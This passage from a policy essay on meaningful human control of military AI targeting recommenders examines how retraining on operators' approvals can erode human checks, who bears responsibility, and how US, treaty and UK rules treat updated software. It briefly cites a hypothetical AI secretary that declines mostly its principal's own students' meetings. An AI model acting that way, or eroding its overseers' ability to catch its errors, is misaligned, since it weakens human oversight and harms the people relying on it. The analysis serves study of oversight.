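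"Appropriate" is no more exact than "meaningful", and the two sets of terms have since merged. By 2025 the draft text in the UN talks used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects that some states had come to see the older phrase as too political, but he considers the new one a continuation of the same idea.

### Too vague, too strict, or in the wrong place

The targeting researcher Merel Ekelhof wrote of meaningful human control in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". It is unclear even what humans are supposed to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people used the phrase for control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks.

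Roff and Moyes reply that the vagueness is deliberate. They use "meaningful" to mark a question that states still have to settle, and they say that how much control is sufficient will be a political choice. That is a fair defence of a slogan for starting negotiations, but it gives little help to an officer who has to decide whether his staff are spending long enough on each file.

Critics also say that strict versions prohibit weapons that armed forces have used for decades without much objection. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as weapons that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that definition, requiring such control is the same as banning the weapons. Wood calls such versions a "ban in disguise". He argues that requiring direct control over every attack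 would rule out ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles, because no person could react fast enough.

Article 36 discussed these guns in 2013. It recorded the argument that they are lawful because operators understand the sensors and control where and for how long the guns run, and it asked the government to define those limits properly. It worried about a slippery slope but didn't ask for a ban. Wood also says that a warhead that splits into several smaller ones might count as several attacks, each needing its own control. Article 36 and Roff and Moyes both allow one attack to include several targets, so Wood's objection applies only to a stricter reading than theirs. But neither paper specifies how far apart the targets may be, so Wood's reading is still possible.

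The third complaint is that the debate focuses on the final decision to attack, although people exercise control throughout planning, design and command. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, cite an analysis that divides the process into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack. They distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise during it. People have more time to think before the problem arises but better information once it has.

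Roff and Moyes accept much of this. They want human control before, during and after hostilities, including in design and training. They disagree with many critics about whether good work at one stage can replace a person's judgement at another. DiNapoli thinks it can to some extent, so less involvement by the operator requires more by designers or supervisors. Roff and Moyes think control at the other stages supports the decision about a particular attack but can't substitute for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which DiNapoli cites, is unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for a lack of control when a weapon selects and attacks targets.

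In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) asks how much control remains when developers have adjusted a display to make agreement easier, even if the results improve. This concern applies directly to decision support. Developers rightly test targeting software together with its operators, but if the operators distrust a correct recommendation, the team changes the display or the training until they accept it. In her example, testers keep rejecting a legitimate target because something next to it looks like a school bus but isn't one. Once the developers remove the distracting detail, the testers rely on the software and are right more often.

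Guidance control helps explain the worry because it requires people to reach their decisions through their own reasoning. An operator who never sees the shape beside the target can't reason about it, and if it is a school bus, she won't know there was anything to consider. Davidovic concludes that pretend control can distract people from better safeguards, or from the option of not using AI for the task at all.

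### Extending the standard to recommendations

Van Diggelen and colleagues explain that remotely piloted drones didn't start the debate about meaningful human control, because people decided to release the weapon. They still include decision-support systems, although the same reasoning might seem to exempt them, because software that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile can lead people further down the chain to use force.

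DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the rules have gaps. He describes three American systems from a 2020 demonstration. TITAN combines and enriches data from various sources, Prometheus recognises threats and generates coordinates, and FIRESTORM pairs the targets with weapons. Together they cover most of the path from sensor to strike. None of them is a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply, and they can also fall outside the legal reviews that armed forces conduct for new weapons.

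He therefore wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control for developing, selecting and engaging targets. He defines control as generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". Unlike most earlier definitions, his doesn't require the ability to intervene in an attack, because at least 30 countries already use defensive weapons that can operate without intervention.

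That requirement is much easier to meet in decision support. The warehouse is not attacked until somebody approves the nomination, so the operator can stop the process by withholding approval. It is harder to make sure that she knows enough to recognize when she should.

The US government is the most important opponent of the standard. DiNapoli reports that it has repeatedly rejected international proposals for meaningful human control, sometimes because it read "control" as manual control. He thinks American practice already amounts to the standard in a disjointed form. His footnotes also record a disagreement between two American commentators about letting AI nominate targets. John Tramazzo argues that it isn't inherently illegal, unethical or immoral, whereas Brad Boyd considers it one of the things AI simply shouldn't do. Tramazzo's view is compatible with a control requirement, since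 a permissible practice can still need conditions. Boyd's view goes further than the standard, because he would object to AI nominations even with good information and plenty of time.

### Three cases

Three invented cases show where the versions of meaningful human control differ. In the first, an operator has ten seconds for each nomination, can reject it with one click, and is the only person who checks it. In the second, an operator has all afternoon but sees only a one-page summary and a score of 0.93, with no access to the video or the intercepted calls. In the third, a commander sets strict limits in advance: rocket launchers that have fired within the past hour, in a marked stretch of open country, away from inhabited buildings, and only until dawn. The software applies these limits, and she approves the resulting nominations forty at a time.

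None of the works judges these exact cases, so the verdicts below are inferences from their wording.

| Version | Ten seconds | Time but no evidence | Limits and batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Fails | Fails | Passes only if the batch is one attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably fails | Depends on the summary | Can pass |
| Roff and Moyes | Fails | Fails | Passes only for a tactical commander and one attack |
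| Tracking and tracing | Fails tracking | Probably fails tracking | Passes tracking for the reasons she foresaw |
| US "appropriate judgment" | Little judgement by the operator | Unclear | Probably passes |

The versions agree most about the operator who has ten seconds to decide. Only ICRAC explicitly requires time to deliberate, but nobody can make an informed decision about a warehouse and its neighbours that quickly. The task matters more than the number of seconds, since ten could be plenty for deciding whether to fire at a rocket falling towards a base.

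The accounts disagree if an analyst has already spent two days on the file. Her work can count towards tracking and tracing, which apply to the whole process and don't require every person in it to understand everything. Article 36 requires both the planners and the operator to have the information, so her knowledge wouldn't excuse an approving officer who had learned none of it, though a good summary might be enough for him.

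The operator with a free afternoon has time to think but little information to consider. A score of 0.93 doesn't tell him why the software chose this building, so it falls short of Article 36's strict wording. Horowitz and Scharre would ask whether the summary contains enough information to ensure that a strike is lawful. It could, if it describes two independent sources and who lives nearby.

DiNapoli's definition could be more lenient. In his example, an analyst carefully writes a request to an AI platform for ten priority targets. She shapes the list, but her control is an illusion if even the developers don't understand how the platform produces it. She doesn't need to understand the code, any more than a mortar crew needs to understand Newtonian physics. He also thinks extensive testing can provide enough understanding, just as Kepler could describe the planets' motion before Newton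 explained it.

On that view, an operator who sees only a score might be in control if the software is well tested, but testing shows only how often the software is right about buildings of a given kind. If 95 percent of nominations with a certain score are correct, the operator still cannot tell whether a particular warehouse is among the other 5 percent, and the law requires attackers to verify each target as far as feasible.

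The versions of meaningful human control differ most over the commander who approves targets in batches. For Article 36 and for Roff and Moyes, much depends on what counts as one attack. Striking forty launchers in a single firing position might be one attack, but striking forty spread over a province is different because each launcher has its own surroundings and risk to civilians. Roff and Moyes also insist that orders from the operational or strategic level don't provide control over attacks at the tactical level. They fear that new technology will otherwise stretch the meaning of "attack" until commanders know very little about the places they are striking.

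Wood would probably be satisfied if the limits were good enough. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can't distinguish a tank from a bulldozer, so its users keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when no farmers are out. He thinks people control a weapon by setting the rules it follows, but he assumes narrow limits on where and when it is used and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Davidovic likewise sees no significant moral difference between picking one target and describing all the targets in an area, if the information is equally good.

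That condition is hard to meet when the commander approves nominations in a batch. If 5 percent of the nominations that satisfy the limits are wrong, a batch of forty such nominations contains two errors on average, and she approves the errors without noticing them. She might find them by opening every file, if the files contained the evidence and she had time to read it.

Tracing is easier here than in the other cases, because she chose the limits, presumably understands them and signs for the batch. Tracking is only partial, because her limits cover the reasons she foresaw, such as inhabited buildings, but not a family that has stopped beside a launcher to change a tyre. Van Diggelen and colleagues would combine early limits with the ability to make last-minute changes. Here, that would require somebody on her staff to keep watching the launchers after she had approved the batch, with authority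 to call off a strike.

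## Whether learning from overrides weakens human control

The commander who approved launchers forty at a time had at least written the limits herself. If the software had instead worked out the limits from the nominations she approved last month, her past decisions would determine which targets she sees, although she never decided on a rule. The published definitions of meaningful human control barely cover this case.

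Several writers have published parts of an argument that such learning weakens human control. The full version below is a reconstruction with four premises:

1. An operator controls the choice of targets only if she could reject a wrong nomination, and would do so, on grounds that the recommender didn't supply.
2. Training on approvals makes nominations fit past approvals more than it makes them correct.
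3. As occasions for rejection become rare, operators check less.
4. Nobody else in the chain supplies the missing check.

Whether learning from overrides weakens human control is partly a philosophical question about what control requires, partly a technical question about how training affects the software's target nominations, and partly an empirical question about how operators and their colleagues behave. Their behavior could differ between headquarters.

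### Grounds of her own

An operator has little control over a system if she can reject its recommendations but can't tell when she should. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, makes this point about any system that recommends actions, and adds that it would then be wrong to hold her responsible for failing to intervene. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to system design, requiring that staff be able to reject an output without disrupting their work and see which model version, data and rules shaped it.

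Her grounds have to come from something other than the score on her screen, though not necessarily from raw video. If DiNapoli is right about testing, they could include tests showing how often the detector confuses crane trucks with launchers, as long as the tests cover the version of the detector she is using.

An article in Small Wars Journal proposes a "comprehension test" for commanders and military lawyers, based on whether the operator can explain, from the software's inputs and logic, why it recommends a particular target. If developers trained the software on officers' approvals, an accurate explanation for recommending a suspected rocket warehouse might be that officers approved many similar buildings. That would explain the recommendation without giving the operator any reason to believe that this warehouse contains rockets.

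### The errors that approvals leave in

Under a rule like NPO's, the score can reflect only operators' responses. Software that fitted their approvals would be right if operators were always right, but it would also fit the approvals they gave when they missed an error.

Suppose software produces 200 wrong nominations a month. Half are crude, such as a bus labelled as a launcher, and operators reject 90 percent of them. The other half are deceptive, such as a crane truck under a tarpaulin, and operators reject 20 percent. Retraining then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often operators rejected it.

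| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Crude errors | 100 | 10 |
| Deceptive errors | 100 | 80 |
| Errors that operators reject | 110 | 25 |
| Errors that operators approve | 90 | 65 |
| Share of errors rejected | 55% | 28% |

Retraining has done some good here, reducing the number of targets operators wrongly approve from 90 to 65. But operators now catch little more than a quarter of the software's errors, even though they check just as carefully as before, because the software no longer makes most of the mistakes they recognise but still makes most of the ones that look right to them. With further rounds of retraining, the share they catch would fall, approaching 20 percent.

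Learning from overrides can weaken human control even where it improves the results. Anyone who values human control only as a way to prevent wrongful strikes should then prefer the retrained software. But an armed force that relies on the operator to catch the software's errors has to accept that she has become a weaker safeguard.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* proposes a tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant facts in its environment. Targeting software can learn about a fact from operators' approvals only if the operators noticed it.

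### Fewer occasions to say no

In the table, errors fall by 55 percent but rejections fall by 77 percent. An operator who judges the software by how often she rejects something will think it has improved more than it has. Learning adds this overestimate to the familiar decline in vigilance, which also occurs with accurate software that never changes.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams fell short of that standard where the AI was better than the people, and exceeded it where the AI wasn't. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The finding doesn't quite support this, because the review compared teams only with the better partner working alone. If software improves from 70 to 90 percent accuracy and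 the team using it improves from 75 to 85, the team now does worse than the software alone, but makes fewer mistakes than before.

The premise is still plausible for targeting staff, though nobody has measured the effect there.

### Whether somebody else checks

Armed forces rarely rely on a single operator. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* rejects the claim that strikes go ahead without meaningful review, saying that analysts verify the intelligence and legal teams review the case. If a headquarters works this way, an operator who has stopped checking may do little damage.

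How many errors a second review catches depends largely on whether the reviewer looks at different evidence from the operator. If an operator and a reviewer each miss 20 percent of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent of errors get past both. If the reviewer reads the operator's summary and accepts the identification without checking it, close to 20 percent still get past both. For example, a lawyer deciding whether an attack on a rocket store would be proportionate has no particular reason to ask whether the launcher in the yard is actually a crane truck.

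Later checks can also depend on users' earlier decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir's Target Workbench, in which optional AI detects signs of civilians near a target. Users confirm or reject this information, which can then be used in checks for possible civilian harm. If a user wrongly rejects a detection, the later check may leave out civilians who are there.

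Retraining could weaken review by lawyers and commanders in the same way as review by the operator. If developers added the lawyers' and commanders' refusals to the training data, the software would make fewer of the errors those people recognise, and a larger share of its remaining errors would be ones that neither they nor the operator recognise.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, conclude from Israel's reported use of such systems that the systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The Israeli military disputes the reports about how it uses them. The argument wouldn't apply to a headquarters that gave every file to a second analyst with the raw video and enough time to check it. Other forces could easily have such a check, but the public record doesn't establish whether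 the units that use Maven, Gospel or Lavender do.

### A record of behaviour

Learning from overrides might also strengthen control. Suppose commanders keep refusing to strike warehouses where families are sheltering. Software that doesn't learn from these refusals would keep nominating such buildings. If retrained software begins to rank them lower, a moral reason has changed what it recommends, as tracking requires.

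Learning from overrides has a real benefit and isn't objectionable in itself, but the software has to infer the commander's reasons from a log that records only what he did. Suppose he rejected ten warehouses, all of them next to clinics and all nominated from radar images. Only he knows whether he was protecting the patients or distrusted the radar. Both explanations fit all ten cases, but only concern for the patients would lead him to reject a warehouse next to a clinic when the image is a clear daylight photograph.

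The operator's actual reason may also have been a bad one. Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons, the reasons people act on, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. She could also be right about the weather but fail to see that rain is a reason to take an umbrella. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons.

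Operators can wrongly approve a strike because they misidentify something or because they don't recognise its importance. One operator may mistake a crane truck for a launcher, while another may see children's bicycles outside and not realise that they matter. Software trained on these approvals learns to reproduce the mistakes along with the good decisions. Recording operators' reasons would help the software distinguish clinics from radar, but it wouldn't correct mistaken reasons.

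A second reply is that people would have even less control over software that didn't learn from their corrections. An analyst who had to relabel the same crane truck every morning for a year would rightly complain that her work had no effect. This is a good argument against software that never changes, but it doesn't show that every click should change the model. Someone could collect her corrections, decide that the detector needs more pictures of crane trucks, and test the new version before release. Her corrections would still influence the software, but only after a person had decided what they meant.

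Human staffs adapt to their commander too. If he always sends back cases that rest on one source, his officers stop bringing them, and few people would say he has lost control of his staff. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), which is about AI agents in general, argues that there is an important difference. A manager can ask a subordinate whether she sees why something matters and correct her in conversation if she has misunderstood, but there is no guarantee that a conversation will change an AI system's underlying dispositions.

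The contrast between this software and conversations with people is a little too sharp, since those conversations don't guarantee human control either. Officers who tell a commander only what he wants to hear weaken his control even without software. The problem therefore seems to be old, but that doesn't make it harmless. Software can also spread it further, because one model can reproduce a commander's habits in every unit that uses it, even after he has left.

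### Learning is not oversight

Descriptions of military AI often include the phrase "human in the loop", and retraining on operators' choices also forms a loop. Wilson and colleagues think the shared word causes confusion. They accept that a program that improves through people's feedback is part of a genuine loop, but they call this an extension of its training and add that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight". They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether the human is helping to train the system or to make a decision.

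Training treats disagreement between software and operators as an error to reduce, and if it works quickly, it may remove the disagreement before an overseer can investigate it. The team that couldn't read radar images, for example, rejected every nomination based on them. If the software learns from these rejections, forty of them lower the score of such nominations until they stop appearing. An overseer with the same log would want to know why one team rejects them all. She would find that nobody on the team can read the images, and she could send them a radar analyst.

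Wilson and colleagues also claim that such systems are far from being deployed in consequential settings. That seems too confident, because three Unit 8200 officers have described analysts using such systems with intelligence leads.

Oversight also covers patterns that no single decision reveals. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that handles a professor's correspondence. It has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a late request. But after a week, it has refused mostly her own students, who tend to ask at short notice, although supervising them is one of her main duties. Baum and colleagues want people to set priorities and limits before the system acts, inspect the pattern of its decisions afterwards, and revise the instructions.

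Every target the software nominates in a month could be defensible even if nearly all of them came from one district, where operators happen to approve fastest. Training on approvals would raise that district's scores further. Someone who reviewed the month's nominations together could ask whether the campaign needed those targets.

### Three thought experiments

In a hypothetical case, software using only the military's databases correctly predicts every decision an operator makes for a year. Headquarters then lets it show her only the nominations she would approve, and she approves all of them.

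If targeting software learns to predict an operator's decisions from its databases, it may show her only targets she would have chosen. Being predictable doesn't deprive her of control, because a careful judge is predictable too. Her control depends on what she would do if she learned something the software didn't know. A year of perfect predictions doesn't settle this. Perhaps no information from outside the databases reached her that year, and she would still reject a warehouse if an aid agency rang to say it had rented the building. Or perhaps the agency did ring, and she approved the strike anyway. The software's predictions would have been right in both cases.

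An essay in War on the Rocks argues that if a weapon system works better without a human in the loop, it will be very hard to justify keeping one on safety grounds. Removing this operator would have changed no strikes all year, so she looks unnecessary on that record. But her value as a safeguard lies in cases that may not have come up that year.

A major takes over a targeting cell whose software learned from her predecessor's approvals and rejections. He approved warehouses as targets based on one phone link, but she wants two independent sources. She can reject what the software shows her, but she can't see the nominations that his rejections pushed below the threshold for display.

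An operator who takes over targeting software that learned from her predecessor's approvals and rejections needs to know how his decisions shaped the target list, and be able to undo their influence, before she can call the list hers. Baum and colleagues' account of reasons suggests a defence of letting her inherit that influence. They argue that many of the reasons a system should track belong to a person's role. If her predecessor was applying the rules of his post, she has the same post and the same rules, and officers routinely inherit standing orders. But she can read a standing order, ask who issued it and cancel it, whereas she may not know she has inherited his habits if they survive only as numbers in a model. Some of those habits may also have had nothing to do with the role, such as a dislike of radar or a readiness to accept weak evidence while his own base was under fire.

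Two targeting systems could produce identical nominations even if developers trained one on operators' approvals and the other on verified outcomes, such as searches that established what each building had contained. An operator using either one would see the same warehouse with the same score.

Tracking depends on what would happen if things were different. If operators began to mistake field kitchens for launchers, the system trained on approvals would learn the same mistake, while the system trained on outcomes would not. An operator therefore has better grounds for relying on the one trained on outcomes, but only if someone has told her how it was trained.

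In another respect, the system trained on approvals is under closer human control than the one trained on records of whether buildings held rockets. If commanders started refusing strikes near shelters, it would adapt. The other system wouldn't, because its records don't include what is near each building.

### Judging when civilian harm is excessive

Training needs a right answer for each example, but facts discovered after a strike don't settle whether it was proportionate. Suppose investigators establish that a warehouse held forty rockets and that two neighbours died. They still have to judge whether the attack was proportionate. Because the legal test concerns what the commander expected, an unexpectedly good or bad result doesn't settle the question either.

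Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that reasons don't always favour a single course of action, even after they have been weighed against each other. The paper is about AI in general, but proportionality is a good candidate for such a case, since civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit.

Two reasonable commanders can disagree without either being wrong, and software that learns from both may adopt a policy that neither would accept. Suppose one approves strikes without warning, but only at night when the street is empty. The other approves daytime strikes, but only after a warning. The approved cases would then include both daytime strikes and strikes without warning. A simple model that scores each feature separately could give a high score to a daytime strike without warning if the records contained no rejection of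 that combination.

There is still a serious case for learning from commanders. Lawyers assess proportionality by asking what a reasonable commander, trained and competent, would have decided in similar conditions. Thousands of decisions by trained commanders look like good evidence of that, and a model of them could usefully warn an exhausted officer that hardly any of her colleagues would approve the strike she is considering. But the model bases its predictions on what commanders have done, and the legal standard is meant to judge those decisions. If a whole force became careless about civilian deaths, a model trained on its decisions would classify careless approvals as normal.

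Some armed forces already use a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which is the expected number of civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without approval from a higher level. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, objects that it replaces judgement about the case with a fixed benchmark. But a senior officer sets the value, can be questioned about it and can lower it at short notice. If a model derived a limit from operators' approvals, no one would have chosen that limit, and the force might not know that it existed.

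Such a limit could also rise gradually. Dorsey warns of anchoring, in which a commander keeps her judgement close to the software's first casualty estimate even when new information supports a different one. Suppose the software also showed her that commanders had usually approved strikes with this level of expected harm. If that reassured her and she approved the strike, her approval would become part of the record and help reassure the next commander about a slightly worse case.

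*Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) raises the concern that autonomous weapons carry out targeting decisions based on general human judgements made in advance, and concludes that legal assessments need human judgement about the particular context. A standard of proportionality learned from operators' approvals and rejections would also lack that contextual judgement, and nobody would have made the general judgement either.

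*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates an operator and software learning together during a proportionality assessment. In its invented case, planners want to disable an air-defence network in a coastal city for an hour by hacking its servers, which could also cut hospital data links. The operator labels the civilian systems at risk and the ethical constraints, the software supplies forecasts and explanations, and equations raise or lower the skill of both. For the first 30 minutes both improve, and the balance between military advantage and civilian harm stays slightly positive. Then trust collapses under uncertainty, the software loses its delegated authority, and the balance fails.

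The simulation can't show that software could learn proportionality, because the answer is built into its equations. Military advantage in the model depends partly on how much authority the software has, so it drops when the operator trusts the software less. In reality, disabling the network would be worth the same to the pilots no matter who planned it. The model also gives the operator's labels a quality of 0.65. That makes sense for a hospital link, which either depends on the servers or doesn't, but it is much less clear what the accuracy of a label of "excessive" would be measured against.

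Software can properly learn the facts that go into a targeting judgement, such as how many people live in a building or how far a blast will reach. But learning even these facts from operators' approvals and rejections is risky. The account of Target Workbench doesn't mention retraining on users' confirmations and rejections. If developers did retrain on them, an operator who dismissed faint signs of civilians because they delayed a strike would teach the software to detect fewer civilians.

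### Who answers for the strike

Suppose a building identified as a warehouse was actually a bakery, and a strike on it killed the bakers. The software had given the building a high score because thirty officers had approved 400 similar buildings as targets over two years. The last officer approved the strike after reading a summary.

Kozlovski separates three senses of responsibility. A person is accountable if she deserves blame, and answerable if she is the one in a position to explain the decision. An action is attributable to her if it reflects her own values. He applies these senses to Herbert, an executive who rejects a job applicant on the advice of accredited hiring software that, unknown to him, is biased against Black women. A 2022 paper by Baum and co-authors, which Kozlovski discusses, concludes that Herbert isn't accountable for the discrimination because he had no way of knowing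 about it.

By the same reasoning, the last officer might escape blame if she had good grounds for trusting the software. She could explain her decision but not the score. The thirty officers could explain some of their approvals, but none of them approved this strike, and they may not have known that their clicks would train the software. Unlike Herbert, the last officer would be partly at fault for her ignorance if some of the 400 approvals were her own careless ones, because she would have helped produce the bad recommendation that later misled her.

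Annett and Giordano expect authority to spread across designers, commanders and operators as systems become more autonomous, which makes it less clear who is responsible for the result. But blame may still fall on one person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame for a failure over which she had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

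One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the gauge the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged equipment that set off the accident. Headlines still blamed human error. Elish doesn't claim that the operators were blameless, but she objects that attention stayed on them and away from the people who had designed the control room and neglected the maintenance.

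The officer who approved the bakery is in a similar position. Her name is on the file, but the file doesn't show the 400 approvals behind the score. Her superiors would also have a motive to end the inquiry with her. Wilson and colleagues quote the scholar Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. No public case shows this happening with targeting software that learns, and blame doesn't always fall on the last person in the chain. After the school strike in Minab, former officials blamed whoever had supplied Maven with old data.

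Baum and colleagues argue that a person who sets the terms on which an AI agent acts must answer for what it does, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand. She owes an explanation, but doesn't necessarily deserve punishment. In the bakery case, the person with that chance was whoever decided to retrain the software on approvals without checking them against outcomes. The last officer would still have to answer for failing to verify the target, which the law requires her to do.

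*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that armed forces assign responsibility through command, and that a commander can delegate to a machine within certified limits on its behaviour. This guarantees that someone is responsible for a strike. But the commander may not understand what she is responsible for, because the software may have retrained many times since anyone certified its limits.

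## Rules for systems that change after approval

An approval given in January covers the software as it stood in January. If developers retrain it every month on operators' choices, the June version may rank targets quite differently. Most military rules on AI deal with weapons, so they leave out much of the software that only makes recommendations. The rules that do cover recommendations tend to let each armed force judge when a change is big enough to matter. The European Union's AI Act has an explicit rule on feedback loops, but the Act excludes military software.

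### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon can include software that points out potential targets to the operator, so the directive would cover a recommender built into a tank's fire controls. It probably doesn't cover the same recommender on a server at headquarters, because it excludes anything that isn't a weapon system.

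It is unclear whether Maven is part of a weapon system, which the Pentagon's dictionary defines as one or more weapons together with the related equipment they need to be self-sufficient. Maven could count as related equipment because its users can order a strike from the screen that shows them the target. But an aircraft can drop a bomb without Maven, and Maven serves many weapons at once. DiNapoli, the US Army lawyer, takes the narrower view that similar software is not part of a weapon system, and that seems the more natural reading.

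A change to a weapon that the directive covers can lead to a new senior review or new tests. Autonomous weapons, apart from some defensive and non-lethal types, need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those approved, so that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review.

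The testing rules apply to both kinds. After the first operational tests, any further change must go through whatever testing the Pentagon's director of operational testing considers appropriate, to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The body of the directive never mentions machine learning, but "any further changes" is broad enough to include a retrained model, and the Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of a change that would require retesting.

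The directive doesn't define critical safety features, so it is unclear what testers would look for. In a recommender, these features might include a block on protected sites and a stop button, and both could work perfectly while the software learned to favour weaker evidence. The directive also requires extra tests for each new "operating state" of a weapon. That suits a machine that switches between modes such as searching and firing, but retraining can reorder a target list without adding a mode.

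The Department of Defense also sees fast retraining as a safety measure. Testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and officials must check before fielding that reprogramming is quick enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is reasonable, since a force that finds its detector mistaking crane trucks for launchers should fix it soon, but it means the directive encourages frequent updates.

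The text does not mention feedback loops. The closest clause requires the senior officials to verify, before an autonomous weapon is fielded, that somebody is monitoring changes in its environment, "data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. If operators begin to approve everything, that is a change in use, and their approvals are data inputs when the software trains on them. But the clause is part of the senior review, which exempts weapons whose targets an operator selects, so it applies to the weapons that depend least on operators' approvals.

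### Revisions since 2023

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). It orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year (Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*). The purpose is to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

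The new version's definitions could matter more than its testing rules, because the definitions determine whether headquarters software is covered at all. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions and complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Mondaq reports that the memorandum also requires agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable or "materially modify" an AI system. Read strictly, such a clause could stop a contractor from releasing a retrained model without the government's agreement, but it wouldn't specify what the government should check before agreeing.

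A separate Pentagon memorandum, on weapons that shoot down drones, gives some idea of how a faster approval process might treat updates. The armed services won't repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The policy covers only counter-drone weapons, but if the Pentagon used the same test for targeting software, the need for a new review would depend largely on whether a model with the same code and newly learned numbers counts as the same configuration.

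The U.S. military's joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to strike, is the document that applies most directly to targeting staff. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report based on the document, says a new chapter foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, humans initiate those actions at present. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same reporting, adds that the doctrine warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, a risk known as automation bias. The press accounts mention no rule on retraining, and outsiders can't check whether the doctrine contains one, because the latest public version dates from 2018.

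### Is a recommender a "means of warfare"?

Outside the United States, the main legal check on new weapons is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a state develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel haven't joined the protocol. The US reviews weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the Pentagon acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

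A recommender isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the dispute is over whether it counts as a "means or method" of warfare under Article 36. The argument for including it is that those words presumably add something to "weapon", and that software that determines which buildings a commander considers can affect civilians far more than a new fuse, which lawyers would review routinely. The argument against is that maps and satellite photographs also inform attacks, and hardly anyone thinks Article 36 requires a state to review a map. A nomination is likewise only information until a person acts on it.

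The map comparison works well for software that displays data but less well for software that proposes whom to attack. Even if the software isn't a means of warfare, the article also covers methods of warfare, or ways of fighting, so lawyers could review the whole procedure by which a force turns nominations into strikes. That review would cover the recommender, the time each operator has and the evidence she sees. States haven't settled the question.

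Even a state that accepts the wider reading has to decide whether a retrained model is "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s 2006 guide to weapons reviews includes weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review. This would be easy to apply to a missile with a larger warhead, but it is harder to apply to a recommender that changes a little every month, because no single change clearly calls for a new review. Reviewers in January also have to predict how the software will behave, which partly depends on what operators approve in February and March. Article 36 contains no rule on feedback loops, though a careful reviewer could ask about them.

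### Two documents that cover decision support

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. This internal directive covers AI across British defence, so a recommender doesn't have to qualify as a weapon to fall under it. It implements the ministry's ethical principles for AI, which include human responsibility, understanding of the system, and the mitigation of bias and harm. A team that retrained targeting software without considering the effect on civilians would find that hard to reconcile with these principles. But under a general duty to manage risk, somebody still has to decide whether a particular monthly update needs fresh approval.

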